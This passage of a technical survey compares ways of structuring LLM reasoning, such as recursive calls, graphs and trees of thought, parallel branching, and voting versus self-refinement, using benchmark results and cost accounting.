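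Much of the benefit on BrowseComp-Plus comes from keeping the text outside the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when it had the documents in a file. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on the pairs task, which requires judging the meaning of almost every entry, because keyword searches can't do that.

More levels don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at one level to 26.0 at two. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level improved accuracy on complex tasks but lowered it on simple searches. A second level lowered accuracy on complex tasks, and in one comparison the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

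The method can also interfere with ordinary reasoning. On a set of long problems with linked parts, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to split each problem, the model reached 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same name for a model that opens a fresh context for a subproblem and returns only the answer. This keeps the intermediate steps out of the main context, but if the answer is wrong, the main call can't use those steps to find the error.

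### Parsing failures

When a program passes on only part of a reply, it first has to find that part. If it looks for "The answer is" and the model has used other words, the program can detect the failure and ask again. Failures that produce a plausible but wrong result are more dangerous, such as reading "1,234" as 1.

In the Game of 24, the model might write "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 10)" when the numbers left are 4, 4 and 10. The subtraction is right, but the model has dropped a 4. No operation on 4 and 10 gives 24, so an accurate evaluator would reject the branch, even though the correct numbers lead to a solution. Counting the numbers left catches this error, because each operation replaces two numbers with one, so four numbers must leave three.

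A misread answer affects only one vote in a voting scheme, but it can remove a whole branch of a tree, and in a sequence of calls it affects everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses at greater depth to such errors. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, which led to failed outputs, and extra levels spread the problem to the calls below.

### The cost of history

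A scheme can read far more text than it writes. Suppose a model revises a 1,000-token draft ten times without changing its length. If the context keeps every version, the first revision reads one draft, the second reads two and the tenth reads ten, for a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens. If each revision reads only the latest draft, the total is 10,000. The model writes 10,000 tokens either way. For n revisions of L tokens, the totals are L × n(n + 1)/2 and L × n, so a hundred revisions of this draft would read 5.05 million tokens in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

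Caching narrows this cost gap. The server can store the intermediate results for each token and reuse them when another call begins with exactly the same text. In the ten revisions that keep every version, 45,000 of the 55,000 tokens were already in the previous call's prompt. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the total cost is that of 10,000 + 4,500 = 14,500 new tokens. Keeping the full history therefore costs about 1.5 times as much as keeping only the latest draft, instead of 5.5 times. The old drafts still take up room in the context and can still mislead the model.

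The server can reuse results only up to the first token that differs, because the results for each token depend on everything before it. Instructions and source material should therefore come first, and text that changes between calls should come last. If the prompt starts with the current time, the server can't reuse the results for anything after it.

Shortening the history has the same effect. When Delethink clears the context, the server has to reprocess the 4,000 tokens carried forward, because different text now precedes them. This is fairly quick, since the model can process existing tokens in parallel. Independent samples benefit most from caching because they share the whole prompt. With 40 samples from a 2,000-token prompt, the server can process the prompt once and reuse the results 39 times.

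## Who decides the structure: the developer, the model at run time, or training

A program that assembles the context for each model call needs a plan of which calls to make. The developer can write that plan in advance, or the model can work it out for each problem. Training can also teach a model to branch, check and merge without an external plan.

Merge sorting in Graph of Thoughts is an example of a structure fixed in code. Such a plan is easy to test and uses a predictable amount of compute, but it only suits problems whose parts the developer knows beforehand. A model that plans at run time can use one step for an easy question and many for a hard one, but it may split the problem badly. A learned structure needs no special prompt, but changing it takes more training. Many systems mix these approaches, for instance by training a model to merge branches while letting the user choose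 the number of branches.

### A graph the model builds as it works

Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*, let the model build a graph one layer at a time:

1. The model reads the question and proposes thoughts to work on, with a strategy for the layer.
2. A further call decides whether each thought is complex.
3. The model answers simple thoughts directly. A complex thought becomes the question for a nested graph, built in the same way, whose final answer becomes the answer to that thought.
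4. Once the layer is complete, the model reads the graph so far and proposes the next layer, stating which earlier thoughts each new one depends on.
5. The process ends when the model marks a thought as final or the graph reaches its maximum number of layers.

The experiments allowed three thoughts per layer, three layers and one level of nesting. In one example, the model had to work out how far away a quasar is from a description of its light. It proposed three thoughts, classified one as complex and gave it a nested graph. A thought in the next layer used all three answers and also got a nested graph. In the last thought, the model gave the right distance, 8 gigaparsecs, but cited a "consensus" and typical quasar distances without showing the calculation.

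The table shows results in per cent for GPT-4o-mini. HybridQA asks questions about tables and text from Wikipedia.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Adaptive Graph of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, options shuffled | 37.4 | 38.6 | 49.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, options in original order | 54.6 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| HotpotQA, graded by a model | 72 | 75 | 80 |
| HybridQA, graded by a model | 68 | 64 | 84 |
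| Game of 24, 20 hardest puzzles | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Crosswords, words right | 2.5 | 3.0 | 11.1 |

With GPT-4o, accuracy on the shuffled questions rose from 39.4% to 57.6%, a relative increase of 46.2%, which is the paper's headline figure. The shuffled questions are the better test because the right option always comes first in the original order, and the high score for direct answers there suggests that the model favours the first option.

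Some of the other gains are less secure. On HotpotQA and HybridQA, GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers. By exact match with the reference answer, the graph did worse than a direct answer on both, scoring 51% against 54% on HotpotQA and 45% against 55% on HybridQA. A correct answer can be worded differently from the reference, so these scores don't show that the answers got worse, but they do show that the gain depends on the grader. On the crosswords, a simpler loop of repeated prompting got 11.0% of words right, almost the same as the graph. Pandey and colleagues also didn't compare the graph with a vote that used as many calls.

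### Changing the plan during a run

Letting operations change the plan, as Framework of Thoughts does, is risky when operations run at the same time. For example, if two branches feed the same merge and one deletes it while the other is adding an input, the outcome depends on which finishes first.

Fricke and colleagues avoid this by limiting what an operation can change. An operation can't alter others that have already run. It can add or remove later operations that the program reaches only through it, but not those that other branches also lead to, so in the example neither branch could delete the shared merge.

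Most of the measured benefit was in speed and cost. For Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, caching repeated operations, on top of running them in parallel, cut the time per puzzle from 31 to 22 seconds and the cost from about 30 to 16 cents. Tuning settings such as the number of branches raised accuracy from 63% to 66% without raising the cost. Fricke and colleagues did not test a fully automatic scheme, so these results don't show whether a changing graph makes answers more accurate.

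A program can also decide only where to branch. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the model writes one greedy chain, the program picks points along it, and the model samples new continuations from those points. Voting among these continuations was about as accurate as voting among chains sampled from the start, but used 7% to 30% fewer tokens and took 38% to 57% less time. Later branching points often gave much better continuations than early ones.

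### A search written into one prompt

*Algorithm of Thoughts* has the model search within its reply instead of having a program run the search. The examples in its prompt include dead ends, whereas ordinary chain-of-thought examples show only the steps that lead to the answer. In one example, the goal is to make 24 from 8, 6, 4 and 4. The worked solution tries 4 − 4 and abandons it. It later tries 8 − 6 = 2, lists what the remaining numbers can make, and finds 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Given a new puzzle, the model imitates this search process, including abandoning branches.

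With GPT-4, this solved 71% of the Game of 24 puzzles in one call each. The paper puts Tree of Thoughts at 69% with about 109 calls, although Yao and colleagues reported 74%. The single call read about 5,450 tokens and generated about 1,000, while the tree read 13,900 and generated 5,500. (The 13,900 supports the earlier suspicion that the 1,400 in the original paper has a misplaced decimal point.)

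Without a program to manage the search, the model made mistakes that a program would have prevented. In 4% of puzzles it found the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly, and in 3% it found a solution and kept searching. Counting both groups as solved would raise the score to 78%. In another 9%, it reached the limit on output length. On crosswords, the method got 52% of words right in two calls. The paper compares this with 46.5% for Tree of Thoughts, but Yao and colleagues reported 60% for it.

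The same paper tested whether training could teach a model to search. Before training, GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the puzzles with either kind of prompt. After training on 900 examples, it solved 12% with ordinary chains and 63% with written-out searches. The written-out searches taught it how to explore and abandon options, which a list of correct steps doesn't show.

### One call outside, a tree or graph inside

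Reasoning models now write such searches without examples in the prompt. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply in which DeepSeek-R1 has to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. The model tries to make a 4 to multiply by 6, fails, tries several products and differences, and then finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. It checks the order of operations and looks for a simpler solution before answering.

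The program that sent the question makes only one call, but the reply contains abandoned branches, checks and results that later steps reuse. In the terms of the survey by Besta and colleagues, this structure is single-prompt and implicit, and the model decides its shape. The name "chain of thought" can therefore now refer to reasoning shaped like a chain, a tree or a graph.

Zhang and colleagues looked for steps in such replies that could run in parallel, and separated those the answer needs from alternative attempts. On the first 100 problems of Humanity's Last Exam, alternative attempts made up 65.5% of these steps for DeepSeek-V4 and 73.8% for DeepSeek-R1. For all nine models, the share was higher on this test than on a set of ordinary maths problems. The companies behind commercial models hide the full reasoning, so the figures for those models, such as 76.1% for GPT-5.5, come from summaries.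 These figures are less reliable because a summary may omit or shorten failed attempts.

### Does the shape predict the answer?

Several groups have extracted graphs from long replies to see whether good reasoning has a recognisable shape. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 replies per question from ten reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each reply into a graph and marked the steps in branches that the model had abandoned. The main measure is

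failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps

They compared replies to the same question, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't explain the result. Replies with a lower fraction were more often right for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Shorter replies also tended to be right more often, though this pattern was less consistent. Picking the reply with the lowest fraction from 64 samples improved accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% compared with picking one at random. They didn't compare this with a vote among the 64.

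To test whether abandoned branches do harm, they took replies that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after an abandoned branch and had the model continue. In other versions, they first deleted the branch or replaced it with a short summary. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
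| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, which fits the evidence that errors in the context lead to more errors. But every reply in the test had already gone wrong, so part of the gain may have come from going back to an earlier point and trying again, rather than from removing the dead end. Deleting passages of similar length that were not dead ends would have tested this.

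*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* describes a more detailed graph. A small Llama model labels every pair of steps by whether the later one depends on the earlier, how strongly and in what way. A second network then predicts from the graph alone whether the final answer is right. The table compares its accuracy on GPQA with the accuracy of predictions based on the length of the reply and of predictions based on a tree, a method that *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) introduced.

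| Model that wrote the reply | Length | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph adds only about two points to the tree's score, so the tree already held most of the useful information. When the network predicted a right answer, it relied most on the first fifth to quarter of the reply, where the model usually planned. When it predicted a wrong answer, it relied more on middle steps that drew on many earlier ones. These patterns in what the network used don't show that drawing on many earlier steps causes errors.

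Even a weak predictor can help to choose among drafts. With five replies per question on MMLU-Pro, the graph method picked a correct one 54.5% of the time. An average reply was right 43.2% of the time, and at least one of the five was right for 68.3% of questions. But an argument built on an invented fact can have the same shape as a sound one, so shape is a poor guide to whether a particular step is true. A similar network identified only 7.9% of the steps that a judge model had marked as false.

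### How much depends on the labels

These graphs are one model's interpretation of another model's text. Feng and colleagues report that all of Claude's graphs compiled, which shows that the code was valid but not that the arrows were right. The failed-step fraction also counts abandoned steps rather than wrong ones, so a reply can follow a single mistaken line of reasoning to the end and have a fraction of zero.

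For the pairwise method, people checked 95 arrows and agreed with the labels 85.3% of the time. The sample is small, since a single reply with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs to judge. The researchers also combined steps that repeat the same content, which can create loops. *ReasoningFlow* would never produce loops from the same reply because its arrows only point forward.

Labels may still be good enough to compare many replies if researchers apply the same rule to all of them. *Playing Psychic* (2026) applies this approach to programming, using a simple classifier with features such as a tree's depth and branching. A graph of one important reply needs more care, because a few wrong arrows could change the explanation.

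### Training a model to branch

A reasoning model normally writes its alternative attempts one after another. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, trained models to write them at the same time:

1. The program starts several branches from the question, each with its own marker, which the model has learned to treat as a cue for a different line of reasoning.
2. An attention mask, which controls what text the model can read, limits each branch to the question and its own text.
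3. When one branch finishes, the program stops them all.
4. The mask then opens, and the model reads every branch and writes one answer. It reuses the cached results for the branches.

The training data contained 6,200 problems with several solutions each. On AIME 2024, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 26.1% with one chain, 41.0% with a vote among eight chains and 48.1% with eight trained branches. With a 7-billion-parameter model, voting and trained branches tied at 68.8% on that contest, and across four maths tests the trained branches led by only 0.6 points. The experiments covered only problems with short answers, so they don't show how well the method would merge proofs or essays.

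The smaller model also scored higher when all branches stopped as soon as the first one finished (48.1%) than when the program waited for the last (42.5%). Wen and colleagues suggest that equal lengths keep one long branch from dominating the merge.

In ParaThinker, the user sets the number of branches, and they all start at the beginning. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to decide when to branch. When the model writes a special marker, the program pauses the main chain and runs several branches. The model then summarises the branches and continues the main chain, and can branch again later.

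Getting the model to start reasoning in parallel was the hard part, because ordinary text contains almost no examples of it. When Zheng and colleagues prompted an existing model for examples, 83.7% of its solutions to GSM8K problems had the right format, but none of its solutions to harder problems did. So they taught the model the format on easy problems, then used reinforcement learning on hard ones. The model averaged 48.9% on four maths tests, compared with 45.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

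Zheng and colleagues also tried hiding the branches from one another with a mask, as in ParaThinker. This version scored 47.1%, so isolation didn't help here. They think the masks the model learned to use on easy problems transferred badly to hard ones.

The reward strongly affected how often the masked model branched. When only correct answers earned a reward, it branched in 13.6% of replies. Rewarding branching itself raised this to 80.3% but lowered accuracy on three of the four tests and left it unchanged on the fourth. During training, the branches moved towards the end of the reply. The model first used them to look for a solution, and later to check one it had already found.

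In a further experiment, the model got rewards for branching during the first 200 training steps and then only for correct answers. It branched less and less in the second phase, while its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%. Branching may have helped the model discover good methods that it could later use in a single chain. But AIME has only 30 problems, and a peak tends to overstate accuracy because it is the best result from any point in training.

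*Parason* trains a model to mark required parts and alternative attempts, and runs them as separate workers. Zhang and colleagues report that this made replies about 1.7 times faster on average with competitive accuracy. The method then adds the text of every attempt to the context, including failed ones. Feng and colleagues' deletion experiment suggests that leaving some of it out might work better.

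### Sharing findings between branches

Isolated branches often repeat each other's work. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets them share findings without training. Each branch writes 2,048 tokens, and the model extracts short findings from the new text, such as a constraint or a counterexample. A program removes near-duplicates and puts the rest in a common pool. In later rounds, each branch reads its own text and a selection from the pool.

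Branches that share too soon may all follow the same idea, so the program lets them work alone until the rate of new findings falls below 40% of its initial level. It stops the sharing when the rate falls below 10%. With 64 branches on the 2025 HMMT contest, average accuracy per branch was 66.8% with this schedule, 63.4% with sharing from the start, and 59.7% when sharing began only after the rate fell below 30%.

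Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than with isolated branches for the same waiting time, but the method needs more computation because the server must reprocess each branch's context when the pool changes. Nothing checks whether a finding is true before other branches read it, so agreement among branches that share a pool is weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples.

Companies reveal little about how their systems do this. Zheng and colleagues note that Google partly credited parallel thinking for Gemini's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Users of such a product may see one reply and no record of how many branches contributed to it.

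### Are hand-built structures obsolete?

Reasoning models have made some hand-built structures unnecessary. They already plan, try alternatives and check their work, and the *RefineBench* results suggest that a further round of unaided revision adds little. The large gains from Adaptive Graph of Thoughts were measured on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were not trained to reason at length, so these gains are weak evidence that the same graph would help a current reasoning model.

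The argument is weaker when the structure gives the model something that a longer reply would lack. For example, the program results in Ma and Zhang's experiment and the code-driven calls of Recursive Language Models both raised accuracy. A program can also start a call in a clean context, while a model writing one reply has to continue with its abandoned attempts still in context.

Hand-built structures also leave a better record, because a program can log what each call read and wrote. It can stop if a total is wrong or a source is missing. Someone auditing a single reply has to rely on an extracted graph, and often has only a summary to work from. Even a log may not show the reasoning inside each call. A bank that must explain a loan decision could reasonably accept a slower scheme to get these records, even if a single call were just as accurate.

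A model can also be trained to work within a structure that the developer has fixed. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a model for competitive programming that works in a fixed cycle of writing a solution, checking it and refining it. Training each skill separately didn't match how the model was used, because in use it had to check its own current solutions and revise them in response to specific criticism. The researchers therefore trained it on the whole cycle. The developer still decides the order of the calls, and the model learns to do each job with the text it will receive in use.

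## Which structure gives more for the same computation

A scheme that makes ten model calls will often beat a single call whatever its structure, because extra computation usually raises accuracy by itself. To learn whether the structure matters, researchers have to compare the scheme with a simpler one that uses the same amount of computation. The usual baseline is a vote among independent samples, whose number can be adjusted to match almost any total.

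### How comparisons mislead

Unequal budgets are the most common problem when comparing structures. Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that one chain of thought might take 300 tokens, three rounds of self-criticism 1,600, and a debate between three copies of a model 2,500. A gain over the single chain could come from the criticism or the debate, or just from the extra text.

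The choice of model can matter more than the structure. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost reasoning models on 100 programming tasks and measured the cost of every call in dollars. GLM-5 solved 66 tasks with one attempt at each, at 10 cents per task. When it wrote two programs for each task and kept the one that passed more of the example tests, it solved 81, at 21 cents per task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 with one attempt at each, at 1.3 cents per task.

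Researchers may also tune one method more carefully than the other, and a baseline that nobody tunes starts at a disadvantage. Tuning can be expensive. Fricke and colleagues' search for better Tree of Thoughts settings on the Game of 24 would have cost $1,224 without caching. Software faults can also affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of the programming tasks at first, and 99 after Yang and colleagues supplied a missing code library.

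Finally, one scheme may have a checker that the other lacks. Some early self-correction experiments used the true answer to decide when to stop, but that information isn't available in ordinary voting.

### Five ways to count the cost

Researchers measure computation in calls, generated tokens, all tokens (including those the model reads), money or waiting time, and the choice of measure can change which structure ranks higher. For example, suppose a question has 500 tokens, a solution 1,000 and a criticism 500. One scheme takes a vote among eight samples. The other writes a draft, then criticises and rewrites it three times. Each criticism reads the question and the latest draft, and each rewrite reads everything so far. Reading costs $1 per million tokens and generating costs $5.

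| Budget | Vote among eight samples | Draft and three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8 | 7 |
| Generated tokens | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| All tokens | 12,000 | 21,000 |
| Money | 4.4 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Tokens generated one after another | 1,000 | 5,500 |

If both schemes answered the same share of questions correctly, revision would be the better choice for minimizing generated tokens. Voting would be better for minimizing total tokens, and much better for reducing the user's wait. The two would cost almost the same.

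The same thing happens in real experiments. Mirzaei tested a form of best-of-n in which the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks one. This method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it generated, while voting read 0.22 to 0.37. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, best-of-n scored 14.1 points lower than a vote that generated the same number of tokens. When Mirzaei also counted the tokens read, the gap grew to 16.8 points.

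Two schemes that generate the same number of tokens can need different amounts of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the computation for attention grows with the square of the context length, so parallel schemes can often generate more tokens for the same total computation. One chain of 32,000 tokens takes about 512 million comparisons between tokens, while eight chains of 4,000 take about 64 million in total.

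### Voting against self-inspection

Two studies from 2024 examined reasoning under a fixed computation budget. Snell, Lee and colleagues asked how best to divide the budget, and Wu, Sun and colleagues fitted curves relating computation to accuracy. Both worked mainly on mathematics and compared smaller and larger models at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. Yang and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a smaller model with more computation could match or beat a larger one on questions that the smaller model already solved some of the time. Neither study counted the calls that judged the answers towards the same budget.

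*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven strategies, including debate, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, and concluded that voting often performed best when given comparable resources. But it used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error, so chance could account for many of the differences.

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with more careful statistics, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Each model wrote 16 independent chains per question. Mirzaei took votes among random subsets of these chains to measure the accuracy of voting at different numbers of tokens, then compared each method with voting that generated the same number. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on MATH-500.

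| Method | Generated tokens per question | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflexion, always retrying | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons across models and benchmarks. In ten of them, a method did reliably worse, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single chain while using about five or six times as many tokens. Voting improved accuracy with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine.

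Mirzaei had to force retries in Reflexion because the smallest model rated every first answer correct and never retried on its own.

These models are small and had no reasoning training, and the experiment could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points. Yang and colleagues tested reasoning models on 60 hard mathematics problems. Having a model write three answers and then choose one raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points across five models. A round of criticism and revision raised accuracy by 0.8 points for the two models with enough room in their contexts.

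The two schemes had the same token limit but different costs. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, revision solved 48 problems at 9.6 cents each, and choosing among three answers solved 52 at 17.6 cents. A vote among the same three answers would have solved 50 at 14.4 cents. At those prices, the money was best spent on Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 57 with one attempt per problem at 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, the DeepSeek schemes became reasonable options.

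### Why independent attempts find more

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared independent solutions with chains of up to eight successive ones, using Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models. In one kind of chain, the model read all its earlier solutions, and in the other only the latest. For the same number of solutions, independent sampling did better on both the 2025 AIME contest and a set of 167 programming problems, even though in theory a model that can read its earlier solutions should do at least as well as one that can't. The researchers tested three possible reasons for this gap.

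The first was the final selection. Independent sampling ends with a vote or a choice of the best program, while a chain normally returns its last answer. Giving the chains the same vote did not raise their accuracy in mathematics. In programming, choosing the best version from each chain narrowed the gap, because it recovered correct programs that later revisions had spoiled. But the gap widened when the selector could use the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct, because the chains had produced correct programs for fewer problems.

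The second possible cause was context length. Chains that kept only the latest solution had inputs about as short as those of independent samples, yet they still did worse than those samples. Gu and colleagues also put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.2% with the longest filler and 62.2% without any. These results make length alone an unlikely cause, although unrelated code doesn't compete with the right solution as an old draft can.

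The third reason, a lack of exploration, had the most support. Successive solutions resembled each other more than independent ones did. As the history grew, Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking fell to fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, even though it had no limit. Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions to a contest problem whose answer is 735, with nearly the same flawed argument. Gu and colleagues found signs in Qwen3-14B's attention patterns of copying from earlier solutions, whether these were right or wrong.

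Chains caught up with independent sampling for two of the three models on the programming tasks when the feedback included errors from every test, even the hidden ones. A real user would rarely have such complete tests.

The study matched the number of solutions, not tokens. The models generated less reasoning in later rounds, so the chains also used less computation per solution, which may account for part of the gap.

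### When building on earlier attempts wins

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared three, six or nine independent chains with the same number of successive steps, allowing 4,096 tokens for each chain or step. Across five open-weight models and three benchmarks, the successive steps scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six successive steps scored 76.7% and six independent chains scored 30.0%.

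The token limit probably explains much of this. A hard contest problem can take far more than 4,096 tokens, so an independent chain may hit the limit before it reaches an answer, while a successive step can continue the earlier work. The gaps were mostly smaller on GPQA's science questions, where Kimi-K2 scored 74.8% with six successive steps and 73.7% with six independent chains. On AIME 2025, it scored 63.3% and 43.3%. The results are also noisy. For GPT-OSS-20B with six steps on AIME 2025, one of the paper's tables lists 60.0%, but another lists at most 50.0% for any method of combining the steps.

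The case for sequential work is stronger when the model is trained for it. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, the model trained on the whole cycle of writing, checking and refining programs did better at every token budget by refining than by making independent attempts. At 160,000 tokens per problem, it solved about 49% by refining and 45% with independent attempts. The researchers had first trained the model to judge programs, which raised the share of correct programs among those it accepted from about 78% to 89%. Its feedback may therefore have been more reliable than that of a model that was only prompted.

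The full system combined both structures, running 16 parallel threads of up to 16 rounds each. It submitted one program per problem, and that program was correct about as often as at least one of 16 samples from the underlying model was correct. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

Switching between models can also restore exploration. Rance and colleagues had already shown that it makes a refinement loop less likely to get stuck. Switching also raised coverage by an average of 3.3 points compared with 60 independent answers from the same mixture of models. The average gain was only about 1.9 points against a better baseline, 60 answers from the strongest model alone.

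Even when the right answer is among the candidates, the system still has to choose it. Mixing models throughout a run lowered final accuracy because the loop also abandoned right answers more often. When Rance and colleagues gradually shifted towards the strongest model, recursive self-aggregation scored 2.2 points higher on olympiad problems and 2.3 points higher on reasoning games than with that model alone.

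What the model receives from earlier attempts also matters. In a preliminary test of sharing between branches, Wang and colleagues collected short findings from 64 attempts at each problem and put a random selection into the context of fresh attempts. Giving a small Qwen3 model 80% of the findings reduced its average token use from 26,714 to 11,924 and made it more accurate than giving it none. Short findings may give the model something to build on without a complete solution to copy. But collecting them took 64 attempts per problem, so the test doesn't show that sharing reduces total computation.

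The studies suggest that continuing from earlier work helps when the first attempt had too few tokens, or when the next call gets useful new information. Using a different model or special training can also help. Otherwise, a reasoning model that has already checked its work tends to repeat its answer, and a fresh sample is more likely to produce a different one.

### Engineering and structure

In the Game of 24 search discussed above, waiting time depended heavily on the software that ran the scheme. The table compares that search with Fricke and colleagues' measurements for other tasks, before caching and tuning. The Game of 24 runs used GPT-4o, and the others used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

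| Scheme and task | Calls one after another | Independent calls together | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Game of 24 | 782 seconds | 31 seconds | 29.6 cents |
| Tree, sorting 128 numbers | 452 seconds | 39 seconds | 15.9 cents |
| Graph, sorting 128 numbers | 259 seconds | 30 seconds | 5.0 cents |
| Graph, merging four documents | 145 seconds | 32 seconds | 6.9 cents |

Running independent calls in parallel made the Game of 24 search 25 times faster with the same prompts and thoughts. The speedup comes from engineering, but the structure limits it because some calls need the results of earlier ones. The parallel times count only the longest path of dependent operations. This assumes that the provider can process all the other calls at the same time.

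The difference in sorting costs comes from the schemes themselves. The graph, which splits the list, made fewer mistakes than the tree and cost less than a third as much. It was only about 1.7 times as fast when both schemes ran their calls one after another, and 1.3 times as fast when both ran them in parallel. Comparing a tree run one call at a time with a graph run in parallel would show a 15-fold speedup, but most of that would come from the software running calls in parallel.

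Tuning can make a structure faster or slower depending on whether its calls run in parallel. An automatic search changed the sorting tree from 20 branches and four rounds of improvement to 14 branches and six rounds, with little change in cost or the number of mistakes. The new version was faster when calls ran one after another, at 398 seconds instead of 452. It was slower when independent calls ran at the same time, at 47 seconds instead of 39, because it had more rounds to wait for.

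### Matching the structure to the task

The evidence for voting is strongest where a program can count the answers. For programming tasks, tests are a better basis for choosing. Yang and colleagues had each of the five models write three programs per task and then choose one. This produced 376 correct submissions out of 500, fewer than single attempts did. The models often failed to return a choice, and keeping the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing by the example tests instead gave 453 and required no model calls for judging.

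Tree search is useful for a narrower set of tasks, such as the Game of 24, where an early mistake ruins the later steps. On Rance and colleagues' reasoning games, GPT-OSS-120B found right answers to 78.0% of the problems with tree search and 79.0% with the same number of independent answers. A reasoning model already abandons many failed approaches within a single reply.

Actions in an outside system are harder to take back. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, Yang and colleagues had models compare several plans before acting, or review their progress every two steps. Neither method raised average success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 tasks with neither method, 82 when it chose between two plans, and 55 when it reviewed its progress. Some of the other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so their results are weak evidence about whether comparing plans can work.

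There is little evidence about which structure works best for open-ended prose when computation is equal. Sharma and Chopra tested joke writing but measured the variety of the jokes, not their quality. Fricke and colleagues tested document merging but did not compare their structure with another. The last row of the table therefore rests on a comparison of feedback that did not match the amount of computation.

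| Task property | Structure to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a program can count | Independent samples and a vote | In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat a vote with the same number of generated tokens. |
| A cheap checker | Several attempts, keeping the one that passes the most tests | From the same programs, Yang and colleagues got 453 right submissions by using example tests and 376 by using a model as judge. |
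| Separable parts | Splitting and merging | In Fricke and colleagues' sorting test, the graph made 31% fewer mistakes than the tree for less than a third of the cost. |
| An early mistake that ruins the later steps | Tree search, if the evaluator can recognise dead ends | Yao and colleagues' tree solved 74% of Game of 24 puzzles. A perfect choice among 100 chains would have solved 49%. |
| Actions that nobody can undo | One attempt by the strongest affordable model | Claude Opus 5.5 completed 148 of Yang and colleagues' 160 app tasks. The best result from a cheaper model with any scheme was 82. |
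| Open-ended prose | A draft, then a revision against an outside checklist | On *RefineBench*, which mixes essays with other problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% after revising with a checklist and 31.3% after revising without one. |
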